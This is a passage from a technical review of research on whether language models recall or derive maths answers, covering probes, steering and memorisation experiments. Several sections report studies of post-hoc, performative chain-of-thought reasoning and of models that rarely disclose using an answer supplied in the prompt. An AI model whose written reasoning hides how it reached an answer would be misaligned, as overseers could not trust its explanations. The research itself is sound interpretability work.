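### Rewarding one side of the direction

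*Reasoning or Memorization? Direction-Aware Diversity Exploration in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Shi and colleagues, June 2026) used such a direction to guide reinforcement learning in mathematics. Some training methods give a model a bonus for varied attempts at a problem. Xia and colleagues wanted to reward varied reasoning but not variations on memorised patterns.

They calculated the direction from mostly the same datasets as Hong and colleagues, plus the 7,500 MATH training problems, which GPT-4o scored on a scale from "memory" to "reasoning". Each problem starts with a score of 0.5. It loses 0.3 if a single textbook formula solves it and 0.2 if it is a routine exercise. It gains 0.15 for each non-trivial step after the first, and 0.2 if it needs an auxiliary construction or an argument by cases. Problems that score above 0.5 count as reasoning.

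Under this scheme, finding the area of a triangle with base 6 and height 5 scores 0, or "pure memorization", although a model that has never seen the problem must still calculate 15. The AIME problem with the answer 70 needs more than one non-trivial step and would count as reasoning, even for a model that has stored the answer. The score measures how routine a problem is, not whether a model recalls the answer.

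During training, each attempt earns $+1$ if its answer is right and $-1$ if it is wrong. The method averages the attempt's hidden states and takes the dot product with the direction. A positive result puts the attempt in the reasoning group, and any other result puts it in the memorisation group. A novelty score $\nu$ between 0 and 1 then measures how differently the attempt would change the model compared with attempts in the reasoning group. The final reward is

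$$\tilde r=\begin{cases}r+\lambda\nu & \text{for the reasoning group,}\\ r-\lambda\nu & \text{for the memorisation group.}\end{cases}$$

Xia and colleagues say their default for $\lambda$ is 1.5, but their list of settings gives 1.0. With 1.5, a wrong attempt in the reasoning group can score as high as $-1+1.5=0.5$, while a right one in the memorisation group can score as low as $1-1.5=-0.5$. Errors in the grouping could therefore seriously distort the rewards. Zero isn't a natural boundary between the groups, since all four questions in the two-dimensional example have positive positions and would count as reasoning.

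The method still worked well. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B-Base was right on a single attempt after three kinds of training: ordinary training with rewards for right answers, training with a bonus for any novel attempt, and the new method.

| Test | Ordinary | Any novelty | Direction-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.4% | 79.3% | 83.0% |
| AMC | 53.0% | 54.1% | 61.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.3% | 17.0% | 19.6% |
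| AIME 2025 | 10.4% | 15.6% | 18.3% |

On GSM-Symbolic, the new method reached 93%, compared with 80% for the general novelty bonus. GSM-Symbolic uses different numbers from GSM8K, so this is good evidence that the model became better at deriving answers. It is weaker evidence that the direction identifies memorisation, because although removing the division into two groups lowered accuracy, Xia and colleagues didn't try dividing the attempts along another direction.

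Their figures also make it unlikely that the memorisation group is mostly recalled answers. After training, 60% of the smaller Qwen3-1.7B model's attempts at AIME 2025 fell into that group, but only 7.3% of its attempts were right. If both figures describe the same attempts, at least 52.7% of all attempts were in the memorisation group and wrong.

### Does the direction survive training?

Xia and colleagues calculated the direction once, before training, and kept it fixed. Training changes the hidden states, so the direction could become outdated even if the two kinds of question can still be told apart from those states. In the two-dimensional example, rotating every hidden state by 90° also rotates the direction that separates the groups by 90°. The new direction still separates them perfectly, but positions along the old one give an AUC of 0.5.

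Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version of it trained by reinforcement learning on GSM8K. A new direction calculated after the training still had an AUC of 1.00, but its cosine with the old direction averaged 0.45 across the layers, which corresponds to an angle of about 63°. Nabi therefore advises researchers to measure a direction's stability rather than assume it. The paper doesn't report how well the old direction sorted the trained model's hidden states.

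Nabi writes that Xia and colleagues assumed their direction stayed stable through training without testing this directly, but they did test it. The direction turned by only 5.75° in the smaller model and 4.86° in the larger one. In the smaller model, the original direction was 92.6% accurate before training and 92.4% accurate after it.

The two studies used different models and training. Xia and colleagues measured only the last layer, whereas Nabi found the largest turn around layer 15. Nabi's result may also depend on the starting model. The *Model Card for Qwen3-0.6B-GRPO-GSM8K-Think-Liger* describes the public version and reports that training raised its GSM8K accuracy only from 56.3% to 60.7%, a small gain for such a large change in the hidden states. It lists the starting model as Qwen3-0.6B, which Alibaba had already trained beyond the pretrained version, but Nabi calls the starting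 model "base" and ran it with custom code. If Nabi started from the pretrained version, the 63° would include the effect of Alibaba's later training, and the reinforcement learning on GSM8K might account for little of it.

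## Can a probe show when the answer was settled during a written solution?

When a model settles on an answer might give a clue to how it reached that answer, since the kind of question doesn't determine this. If a probe can read the final answer from the hidden states before the model has written the steps that should produce it, the answer didn't come from those steps, and the written solution may be a justification added afterwards.

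Probing for the answer would be the natural hidden-state test for a miracle step, because it might show whether the model had the answer before the unexplained jump, or even before the first line. Gai and colleagues looked for early answers by cutting solutions short and making the model answer immediately. Researchers can apply a probe at every token without disturbing the solution.

### Answers that form on the page

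Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) tested this on arithmetic problems with letters in place of some numbers, at five levels of difficulty. A model might have the answer before it starts writing and then explain it, which they called Think-to-Talk, or it might work out the answer as it writes, which they called Talk-to-Think. They trained linear probes at each token and layer to read the values that the model had to calculate, and found that the models worked out their answers during the written reasoning. The published version is titled *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2026).

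Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found the same pattern in a counting task. The model had to decide whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list, and it wrote out the count one item at a time. The probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51, no better than chance, with one item still to count, and 0.97 after the last item. This would be expected if the model derived the answer as it wrote, because both answers remain possible until the last item is counted.

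Xu and colleagues tested 12 tasks. On questions of everyday knowledge, the probe could often pick out the answer within the first few tokens. But on almost every task, these early readings were less accurate than the model's own answers without written reasoning. Xu and colleagues therefore call the early signal a rough "gist" of the answer. An early readout can reflect an answer that the model leans toward but has not yet settled on.

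### Easy questions and hard ones

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. They used four-option questions from MMLU and from GPQA-Diamond, a harder set of graduate-level science questions. At many points in each written solution, they tried to predict the model's final choice in three ways: with a probe, by making the model answer immediately, and by having another model read the text so far and name the answer if the solution had reached one.

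Linear probes on single tokens did hardly better than guessing. An attention probe was more successful. It combines the hidden states of all the tokens so far and learns how much weight to give each one. A model may represent its answer clearly at only a few tokens, and an attention probe can find them.

On MMLU, the probe was often right from the start, well before the reader of the text could name the answer. Boppana and colleagues measured this mismatch by comparing how fast the two accuracies rose. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.95 over a solution while the reader's rises from 0.30 to 0.90. The difference between the two gains is 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45. In this case, the text mostly reveals an answer that was already available. The researchers call such reasoning performative.

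| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

For R1 on the hard questions, the probe's and the reader's accuracies both started near chance and rose together, so the written steps seem to have contributed to the answer. But a value near zero doesn't by itself rule out an early answer, because a probe with a large, constant lead over the reader would also score zero.

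In one example, R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". Before the reasoning began, the probe gave the model's eventual choice a probability above 90%. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same.

Boppana and colleagues say the tests differ because MMLU questions mainly require recall of facts, which is different from having stored the answer to a test question. An answer could also be readable early because the model completed a short calculation before it started writing. They found that answers were readable earlier in larger models, but larger models have stored more facts and can also calculate more without writing, so the trend doesn't show whether recall or calculation is responsible.

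### Steering an answer before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, probed models before they had written anything. They tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a social action is acceptable, whether a statement about sports is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from some premises. The probe was the difference between the mean activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and those it answered "no".

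They also tested how much the answer depended on the reasoning. For 50 correct responses per model and task, they replaced the reasoning with either an ellipsis or an altered version that implied the opposite answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Task | Probe's AUC | Answer changed, reasoning removed | Answer changed, misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
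| Social actions | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logic | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probe predicted the models' answers to the anachronism questions almost perfectly before the reasoning, yet misleading reasoning changed most of those answers. An answer can therefore be predictable early without being final. On the logic questions, the probe predicted the answers poorly, but removing the reasoning changed few of them, so the models could mostly reach them without it. Poor prediction before the reasoning therefore doesn't show that the model needs the written steps.

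Cox and colleagues then steered the models along the probe's direction at every generated token. This changed answers more often than an equally large push in a perpendicular direction, so the probe's direction has some influence on the answer. However, the perpendicular push also changed many answers, up to about half at high strengths.

To see how the models justified the wrong answers that steering produced, Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini sort them into three types.

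- In a *confabulation*, the model invents a false premise that supports the answer. One model stated that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which made a sentence about him shooting a free throw plausible.
- In a case of *non-entailment*, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. Another model correctly noted that limes were the cheapest fruit and then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.
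- In a *hallucination*, a premise is false and the conclusion doesn't follow either. Some of these texts were barely coherent.

Non-entailment most resembles a miracle step, because the answer does not follow from the argument before it. In a sample of 200 steered responses, GPT-5-mini labelled 40 as non-entailment, 47 as confabulation, 108 as hallucination and five as sound. So steering most often damaged the reasoning as a whole. The experiment shows that altering a model's internal activity can produce an unsupported conclusion, but not that such conclusions normally arise this way.

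The steering also continued through the final answer, so it may have pushed the model towards the word "yes" or "no" without changing an earlier decision. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer. They also tested GPT-OSS-20B, a model trained to reason at length, but the probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering did no better than the control. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports the mismatch between reasoning and answer without steering or planted hints. The individual reasoning steps are often sound, but the model has already settled on an answer and ignores them.

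### A decision or the next word?

A high probe score in the middle of a solution could also mean that the model is about to write the answer. Just before a model writes a word, its hidden state must contain what it needs to produce that word. If the word is the final answer, a probe can succeed by detecting the upcoming word, whether or not the model has decided on an answer.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, November 2026) separated these explanations with artificial puzzles called DecisionDepth. Each puzzle has several named candidates, one of which is right. The researchers had Qwen3.5-4B write out its reasoning and kept only correct solutions. In 353 of these, the model named a wrong candidate before the right one. They trained the same kind of small probe on the hidden state one token before that first wrong name, once to predict the candidate about to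 appear and once to predict the final answer.

The probe identified the upcoming wrong candidate with an accuracy of 0.966, and the final answer with an accuracy of only 0.221. Guessing would give 0.234 for the upcoming candidate and 0.186 for the final answer. The rates differ because the upcoming candidate is always wrong, which leaves one fewer to choose from. Han and colleagues subtract guessing from each accuracy and compare the remainders:

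$$(0.966-0.234)-(0.221-0.186)\approx0.70.$$

The gap was 0.575 for Llama 3.1 8B. The same pattern held at layers 20, 24 and 28 of Qwen as well as at its last layer, 32, so it isn't just an effect of the final layer preparing its output.

They also followed the final answer towards the place where the model first wrote it in its conclusion.

| Position | Accuracy for the final answer |
|---|---|
| 16 tokens before | 0.182 |
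| 4 tokens before | 0.393 |
| 1 token before | 0.857 |
| 2 tokens after | 0.389 |

The probe was at chance sixteen tokens before the answer appeared, and its accuracy fell afterward. If it were detecting a settled decision, the signal should have persisted once the model had written the answer down. A signal that peaks and fades fits better with the model preparing to write a word.

To check whether the probe was too weak to find a decision, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right candidate to the hidden states. At a tenth of full strength, the signal raised the probe's accuracy to 0.317, so the probe would have detected a natural signal of that size and form. It could still miss a decision that the model represents in another way.

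In an exploratory experiment, the researchers replaced the hidden state before one candidate's name with the state from before another's. The next name changed to match in 70% of cases, but the final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without the swap. This is partly unsurprising, since the state just before a word has to encode that word. Still, the next word can clearly change without changing the eventual answer. A separate attempt at steering failed its own check, changing none of 400 answers at the point where it should have worked, and the researchers draw no conclusion from it.

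Han and colleagues then report a counterexample to their own result. They gave MMLU questions to Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode and applied an attention probe to all the text so far. They looked at points where the next option letter in the text differed from the model's final choice. At layer 22, the probe beat a constant guess by 62.8 percentage points when predicting the final answer and by 23.0 when predicting the next letter. Even before the model had mentioned any option, the lead for the final answer was 40.2 points. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, so its predictions followed the model's choice rather than the correct answer.

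The final answer has an advantage in this comparison because it stays the same throughout a solution, while the next letter keeps changing. The task, model, positions and type of probe also differed from those in the first experiment. An attempt to vary them separately failed because the probes for the next candidate didn't train properly on DecisionDepth. In a further exploratory run with Qwen3.5-4B, the model from the first experiment, the comparison on MMLU also favoured the final answer at one of the two layers tested. The reversal is therefore less likely to be due to the choice of model than to the task or the method.

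The objection is weak against readings that Cox and colleagues took before any reasoning, when the next word is the start of an explanation. It matters most for readings just before a candidate answer appears, where a miracle step occurs. *Why2Speak* (2026) similarly warns that probes at the end of written reasoning may pick up information copied from the text. Its probe for a model's decision performed about as well as a text-only classifier for three quarters of the reasoning, with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.68, and then reached 0.976 at the end.

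### Reading a sudden jump

Suppose a model writes a four-line solution to the AIME problem that asks for the sum of all bases $b > 9$ in which $17_b$ divides $97_b$. It rewrites the numerals as $b+7$ and $9b+7$, notes that the first must divide the second, and finds that base 10 fails because 17 doesn't divide 97. Then it states that the sum is 70. The answer is right, but the first three lines don't derive it. A perfect probe for the model's final answer could give one of three results.

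| When 70 is readable | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Before the first line | The model had 70 available before it wrote anything, so the written steps didn't supply it. |
| Only just before the model writes 70 | The model is about to write 70. It may have retrieved, calculated or guessed the number at that point. |
| At no point | The probe has missed the information, or the model picked an unlikely token by chance. |

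With a real probe, an early result also needs to be compared with a classifier given only the problem's text, because the text alone might be enough to predict something about the answer. If 70 passes that check and remains readable through all three lines, the written solution looks like a justification added afterwards. But the model could have calculated 70 while reading the problem or stored it in training. The probe can't distinguish between these possibilities, because in both cases the hidden states contain 70 before the first line.

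Testing the version with $87_b$, whose answer is 42, would help to separate these cases by showing whether the probe finds 42 or still finds 70 before the first line. But that evidence would come from comparing two problems, and timing alone would not provide it.

The late result is just as ambiguous. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) describes a model's solution to an AIME 2024 problem that had several relevant-looking steps but reached the correct answer, 80, without deducing it. The model wrote that its reasoning didn't support the number. The earlier steps had not raised the chance of a right answer, and such guesses at the end were usually wrong. A firmly stored answer should come up more reliably, so this one was probably a lucky guess.

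A probe's failure to find the answer is the least informative result. The hidden state just before a token determines that token's probability, so a probe that finds nothing even there has probably missed the answer. And as the logic questions showed, a model may be able to reach an answer that a linear probe can barely read.

### From four options to a thousand

Most of these studies gave the probe only a few possible answers. Cox and colleagues used two, Boppana and colleagues four, and Han and colleagues a short list of names or letters. Xu and colleagues included AIME problems, but GPT-4.1 first turned them into multiple-choice questions by inventing wrong options. The right number therefore appears in the prompt, and a model can recognise it or eliminate the others without producing it. A probe might be able to read the answer much earlier in this format than in the contest's own format,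 which has no options.

The AIME has produced roughly 1,000 problems since 1983, about one for each possible answer, so a probe with a separate class for every integer would have almost no examples of each class to learn from. A probe for the first digit needs only ten classes, but it could not distinguish 70 from 71 or 700. The model also repeatedly writes the 7 in $b+7$ in this solution, so the confusion that Han and colleagues found between an answer and the next word would affect almost every line.

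One way around this is to use the model itself to decode its hidden states. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took single hidden states from a written solution and inserted each into a run where the model had to answer the same question without reasoning. This works for open answers because the model produces the number itself. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 0.4% of multi-step arithmetic problems correctly without reasoning, but some of the inserted states made it give the right answer. Across 25 tasks, however, only 17% of the inserted states led to a right answer, while the model was right 46% of the time without one. Inserting a state often spoils an answer, so a wrong answer is little evidence of what the state contained.

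*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to competition mathematics. Three of its four tests, including MATH-500 and AIME 2025, have open answers, although Han and colleagues describe its results as multiple-choice. Scalena and colleagues cut each solution after every sentence, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence. In GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to MATH-500 problems, the largest single rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so the answer tended to emerge in one sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. It came 43–68% of the way through GPT-OSS-20B's solutions, depending on the test, but only 13–23% of the way through those of Google's Gemma 4 26B.

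They then trained an attention probe to tell whether the model had no answer yet, a temporary one or its final one. This probe doesn't need a class for each of the thousand possible answers, because it only detects whether the model has settled on one. After training on MATH-500, it located the point where GPT-OSS-20B settled, either exactly or up to two sentences late, in 92% of MATH-500 solutions and in 69–97% on the other tests. A probe like this could show whether a model had settled before a miracle step.

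To test whether the working mattered, Scalena and colleagues changed 20% of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to AIME 2025 problems by up to 5. The model kept its answer in 61% of cases when they altered only the text up to the boundary and cut off the rest, and in 95% when they altered only the text after the boundary. The earlier working therefore influenced many of the answers. The model should keep a recalled answer more often despite such errors, so the same test could be useful on solutions with miracle steps.

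These results leave out the cases where recall is easiest to suspect. Scalena and colleagues wanted to study reasoning that improved the result, so they discarded every solution to a problem that the model could answer correctly without written reasoning. If a model had firmly stored the answer 70, it would have answered correctly at once, and its solution would have been discarded.

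## Do recall and derivation exclude each other inside a model?

The probes described so far mostly sort problems or answers into two classes, as though a model either retrieves an answer or works it out. To test that assumption, researchers need a model whose memorised answers they can identify with certainty, which they can get by training a model on wrong answers.

### Memorising wrong sums

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks. The first was adding two four-digit numbers, with 40,000 sums for training and 10,000 for testing. The second was answering two-step questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", with 6,400 questions for training and 1,600 for testing. For this task, the training text also stated the individual facts.

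The researchers replaced some of the training answers with random wrong ones. They tried rates between 2% and 10% but concentrated on 5% (2,000 sums and 320 questions). For the sums, every digit of the wrong answer differed from the corresponding correct digit, so a model that gave that wrong answer must have memorised it.

By the end of training, the models answered almost all new problems correctly and also reproduced almost all the wrong answers from their training data. But the addition model had first learned to add. At step 4,000, it gave the correct answer to nearly all the corrupted sums, although those correct answers had never appeared in its training data. It switched to the wrong answers only after step 5,000.

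The model might have skipped the addition for those sums, or it might have done the addition and overridden the result. The logit lens results favour the second explanation. At layer 2 of the fully trained model, the lens gave the correct first digit for about 50% of the corrupted sums and the memorised digit for about 10%. Always choosing the most common first digit would be right about 22% of the time. At layer 3, the lens gave the correct digit for about 0% of the sums and the memorised digit for about 100%. A larger model, with the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B but trained from scratch, showed the same shift from the correct digit to the memorised one.

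On the two-step questions, a linear probe at layer 5 identified the correct person for just over 30% of the corrupted examples, compared with 5% for guessing. Only 64 questions were left to test the probe, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

The correct sum was also easy to bring out. When Du and colleagues supplied its first digit, the model completed the rest almost perfectly.

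### Disrupting the calculation also disrupts the memory

To answer the question about Adam, a model must identify his mentor, Drew, and then Drew's crush. It can give a memorised wrong answer without identifying Drew. Du and colleagues removed the directions that let a linear probe identify the mentor, much as Elazar and colleagues had done with grammatical properties. This substantially lowered the probability of the memorised answers, especially at layer 2, though it harmed correct answers to new questions more.

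In the addition model, memorised answers seem to draw on many parts of the input, much like the partly distributed shortcut in Qwen2.5-Math. Switching off the attention heads that read the thousands digits hurt performance on new sums more than on memorised ones. Switching off those that read the hundreds digits hurt performance noticeably on memorised sums but only slightly on new ones.

One neuron shows how a memory can modify a calculation. The correct answer to $3536+4028$ is 7564, but the model had memorised 6108. Before the model memorised this answer, the neuron was active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. Afterwards, its pattern was roughly the same, but its activity on this sum had fallen from 2.07 to 0.18. Restoring the earlier activations in the feedforward blocks removed much of the memory and barely affected new sums.

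The answer 6108 is still recalled, because the model would have answered 7564 if it had never seen the wrong label. But the experiment weakens two kinds of evidence for derivation. If a probe found 56, 28 and 49 in the hidden states while a model worked on the AIME problem whose answer is 70, the model could be doing the calculation but still giving a stored answer. If disrupting those numbers made the model miss the answer, it could still have been recalling it, because recall might depend on those numbers too.

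### A correct result that the model doesn't give

Pretrained models can also carry a correct result that they fail to output. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied three-digit additions in Google's Gemma 2 2B. The model got only 1.04% of nearly 320,000 sums wrong, so they built a set of 800 sums balanced between right and wrong answers. They trained probes on the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the answer.

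In the last layers, the probes predicted with about 92% accuracy which hundreds digit the model would write. Other probes identified the correct hundreds digit with over 90% accuracy, even though the model often wrote a different one. Probes that combined or compared the two kinds of information predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the model would be right. The best reached about 95%, compared with 50% for guessing.

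Errors are much rarer in ordinary use than in the balanced set, so if a detector were 95% accurate on both right and wrong sums, only about 17% of the sums it flagged would be wrong. Detectors trained on bare sums also worked on the addition steps of GSM8K problems. They were about 85% accurate when the model wrote each step as an equation and up to 72% accurate when it wrote freely.

The probes might have done the addition themselves. Sun and colleagues found that a probe could read the digits of both numbers at layer 5 with 88–100% accuracy, but no probe could read the correct result until much later layers. This makes it less likely that the probes were adding, though later layers might represent the two numbers in a form that is easier to add. The researchers conclude that the hidden states probably contain "partial, noisy information" about the result.

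This experiment doesn't show where that information came from. Gemma could have calculated the digit or memorized the sum, and the test didn't separate sums it had seen from new ones. The result does support Belinkov's warning that a model may not use the information a probe finds.

### Calculations built from stored pieces

The distinction between recall and derivation can also be unclear within a single calculation. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four pretrained models, including Llama 3 8B and 70B, and concluded that they do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". For $226-68$, one neuron raises the scores of all numbers between 150 and 180, while others respond to different patterns in the two numbers, and together they favour 158. About 200 neurons per layer were enough to explain most of Llama 3 8B's behaviour on such problems.

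Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found something similar in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated that the sum was near 92 and, in parallel, used a memorised table to find that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. It then combined the two results to get 95. The model therefore derived the answer partly from a recalled fact.

Lindsey and colleagues also found a model using both routes to reach a single answer. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model internally went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but a direct association between Dallas and Austin also contributed. When the researchers replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, the model answered Sacramento. The researchers selected these examples, and their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts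 they tried.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). They looked for directions in the weights of OLMo 2 7B that matter little on average across many texts, and removed them from three layers. Their theory was that a model uses such directions for particular items rather than general skills.

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
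|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit harmed mathematics more than factual recall but much less than recitation. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorised arithmetic facts, or exact calculation may need specialised directions that few other tasks use. Only the first would be a kind of recall, so a task's position in the table doesn't measure how much of it the model recalls.

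### Scoring memorisation token by token

If recall and derivation can mix within one answer, their balance may also change during a written solution. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, tried to score each token separately. They used OLMo 2 13B because its training text is public and searchable.

At each token, they took the model's 20 likeliest candidates $x_1,\dots,x_{20}$ and compared their probabilities with how often each candidate follows the same preceding words $w$ in the training text:

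$$s_{\text{local}}=\rho\big(P(x_i\mid\text{context}),\ \text{count}(w\,x_i)\big).$$

Here $\rho$ is the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings agree perfectly and around 0 if they are unrelated. Two further scores count how often each candidate occurs together with influential words from the question or from the solution so far. The token's overall score is the highest of the three.

In one example, the model had to count how many times a fruit appeared in a list and wrongly wrote "appearing 5" times. The local score was 0.81, while the other two were 0.24 and 0.03. Li and colleagues conclude that the model had produced a common phrase instead of counting. On ordinary GSM8K problems, the local score was the highest of the three for 67% of the wrong tokens. In faulty steps of applied mathematics problems, the token with the highest overall score was wrong 45.5% of the time, compared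 with 15.8% for a randomly chosen token.

On familiar problems, correct steps scored higher than incorrect ones. The order reversed when the researchers made the problems unusual, for example by using larger numbers or binary notation, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 82.0% to 25.6%. The habits that raise the score therefore seem to help when a problem matches the training text and hurt when it doesn't.

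The scores measure agreement with common patterns, which is broader than recall. After "2 + 2 =", the token "4" is likely to be both the most frequent continuation and the result of a correct calculation. Taking the highest of three correlations also inflates the score. With 20 candidates and three independent correlations whose true value is zero, the highest would still average about 0.19. Li and colleagues can use the scores to compare groups of tokens, but a single high score doesn't show that a token was recalled.

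### The pull of an available answer

A model that has both an answer and an argument available may not give them equal weight. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?*, a different team from the one behind the completion test, studied this by putting answers in the prompt. They used 158 familiar problems that other researchers had subtly changed so that the usual answer no longer applied. Five models took all the tests, with these average results:

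| What the prompt added to the problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 89.5% |
| Reasoning that included the answer | 77.0% |
| The same reasoning with the answer masked | 57.8% |
| The reasoning without any sentence that revealed the answer | 46.5% |
| Nothing | 28.6% |

When the answer and the reasoning conflicted, the models were right 56.6% of the time if the answer was correct and the reasoning was wrong, and 41.4% of the time if the answer was wrong and the reasoning was correct. Without Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which accounted for much of that gap, the figures are 54.6% and 45.4%.

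The researchers conclude that models' memories are anchored mainly to answers. Because the prompt contained the answers and the models could copy them, however, the experiment doesn't measure memory. Supplying the reasoning with the answer masked also doubled accuracy, which shows that the models used the argument as well. The finding more relevant to recall is that, across ten models, only about 20% of responses mentioned that the prompt had supplied the answer. If models treat stored answers similarly, they will rarely say in their written solutions that they recalled the answer.

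### Measuring shares instead of assigning labels

These results suggest that a probe for competition problems should estimate how much each source contributed. Suppose a model answers the AIME problem correctly 95% of the time. It would be right 70% of the time if it had never seen the problem, 60% if it could recall the answer but not calculate it, and 5% if it could do neither. Accuracy falls by 25 points without recall and by 35 without calculation, but by 90 without both. The two sources overlap, because either one alone would often have been enough.

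The Shapley value, a standard way to divide credit, averages each source's effect with and without the other:

$$\text{recall}=\tfrac12\big[(95-70)+(60-5)\big]=40,\qquad \text{derivation}=\tfrac12\big[(95-60)+(70-5)\big]=50.$$

With a yes-or-no label, this answer would count as derived, which would hide a large contribution from memory. The 60% would be hard to measure, because Du and colleagues' results suggest that disabling the calculation may also damage the memory. The 70% would be easier to measure, because researchers could train two copies of a model, one with the problem in its training data and one without, and then train a probe to predict the difference in accuracy between them.

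Yes-or-no labels still work at the extremes. A correct answer to a fresh problem can't come from a stored copy of it, and the small models that Schaeffer and colleagues studied solved MATH problems almost only by reciting memorized solutions. Even in those models, recall varied in strength. Sampling tokens more randomly cut the accuracy of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for lightly contaminated ones, and longer solutions were harder to reproduce.

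### From four-digit sums to contest problems

Du and colleagues trained their models on the same sums about 600 times, far more often than most models are likely to be trained on a contest problem. Their models learned to add before they memorised the exceptions, and large models may not follow that order. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, found that Pythia models learned much of their memorised text while still learning basic grammar, or earlier.

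More importantly, the memorised sums were wrong, whereas contest answers in training data are usually right. If a model can already derive 70, training on that answer has little to correct, so the model may memorise little. If the problem is far too hard, the model has no working calculation for the memory to build on. Recall and derivation may therefore be most entangled on problems a model can solve only some of the time.

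The examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku make it plausible that large models combine recall and derivation, but those examples involve one or two simple steps. A closer test would add contest problems with deliberately wrong answers to a capable model's training data. If the model then gave the wrong answers while a probe could still read the right ones, the finding would extend to competition mathematics.
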